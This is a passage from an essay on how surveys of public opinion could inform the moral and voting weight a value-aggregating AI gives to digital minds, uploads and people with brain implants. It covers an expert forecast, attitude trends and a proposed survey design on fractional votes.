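For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds, about how they expected public opinion to develop. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious upload. The median participant gave a 50% chance that someone would create one by 2050. Within a decade of the first digital mind, they expected moderate public support for protecting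 digital minds from harm, but limited support for giving them full civil rights.

That forecast separates protection from political standing, which most of the other research doesn't. It suggests that a rule against switching off an upload would meet less resistance than a rule giving it a vote. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably had too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. For the questions about public support, they also told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. The public might well be more generous to an uploaded person whose family still talks to him.

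### Present opinion and extrapolated volition

Good data on these attitudes would still help a designer. Ratings of many cases could provide a first draft of a scale and show which features people care about, such as whether a device restores an ability or enhances it. They could also help predict whether the public would accept a rule. For example, a designer who wanted to avoid a fight over the AI would need to know if nine out of ten people thought it outrageous to take a tenth of a vote from a stroke patient.

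Surveys record what people say now, which can rest on a mistake, as when Fred asks for the wrong box. They don't measure the extrapolated volition that CEV is supposed to follow. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the public to greatly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. If the experts are right, a weight based on public opinion would build that mistake into the AI.

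Present opinion also changes. In the Sentience Institute's representative samples, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends across survey waves, but a rule that a designer fixed in 2021 might already have differed from public opinion by 2024.

People's reasons for their ratings may help predict which ratings would survive extrapolation. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found that moral approval of uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered. If their objection depends on a belief about souls, more knowledge could strengthen or remove it, depending on whether the belief is true. A rating that drops after a bombing seems likely to recover with reflection. It is harder to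 predict whether disgust would survive, because some people would like to stop feeling it, while others regard purity as one of their deepest values and might keep that value however long they reflected.

The link between familiarity with science fiction and approval of uploading is ambiguous too. Reading about uploads may help people understand them, in which case approval might rise with extrapolation. Or people who already like the idea may choose to read more science fiction. Laakasuo and colleagues measured familiarity and approval at the same time, so their data can't show which came first.

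### A survey about fractional votes

A useful study would ask about welfare and votes separately. Researchers could describe the engineer and ask how much his pain should matter compared with anyone else's, and then how much say he should have in a decision about humanity's future. For the second question, participants would first choose between no vote, part of a vote and a full vote. Only those who chose part of a vote would see a slider, because showing it to everyone could push them towards a fraction.

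Each participant would answer for a series of cases, such as the woman at five stages of her operations, to show which participants draw a sharp line and which judge by degree. The researchers could vary one detail at a time between participants: whether her implants restored lost abilities or enhanced normal ones, whether her wishes had changed, and whether a company had trained the new parts. Participants would also rate several ordinary human groups on the same questions, to check for hostility. The sample would need to be representative of each country, with enough extra brain implant users to show whether they answer differently.

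Asking which rules people would accept would be just as important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% want a full vote for the engineer, 45% want none and 10% want half a vote. The average is 0.5, but 90% prefer something else. If most of them would tolerate half a vote, it could serve as a compromise. If both large groups reject it, as the two physicists rejected the middle figure, the average would be useless to the designer.

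The researchers could then repeat all the questions after a weekend of discussion, in which participants heard from people with implants and saw how a small change in weight can switch the outcome. If most people moved in the same direction, that would be modest evidence about where longer reflection might lead. But a weekend is much shorter than the decades of further growing up that Yudkowsky imagines, and one-sided speakers could mislead participants.
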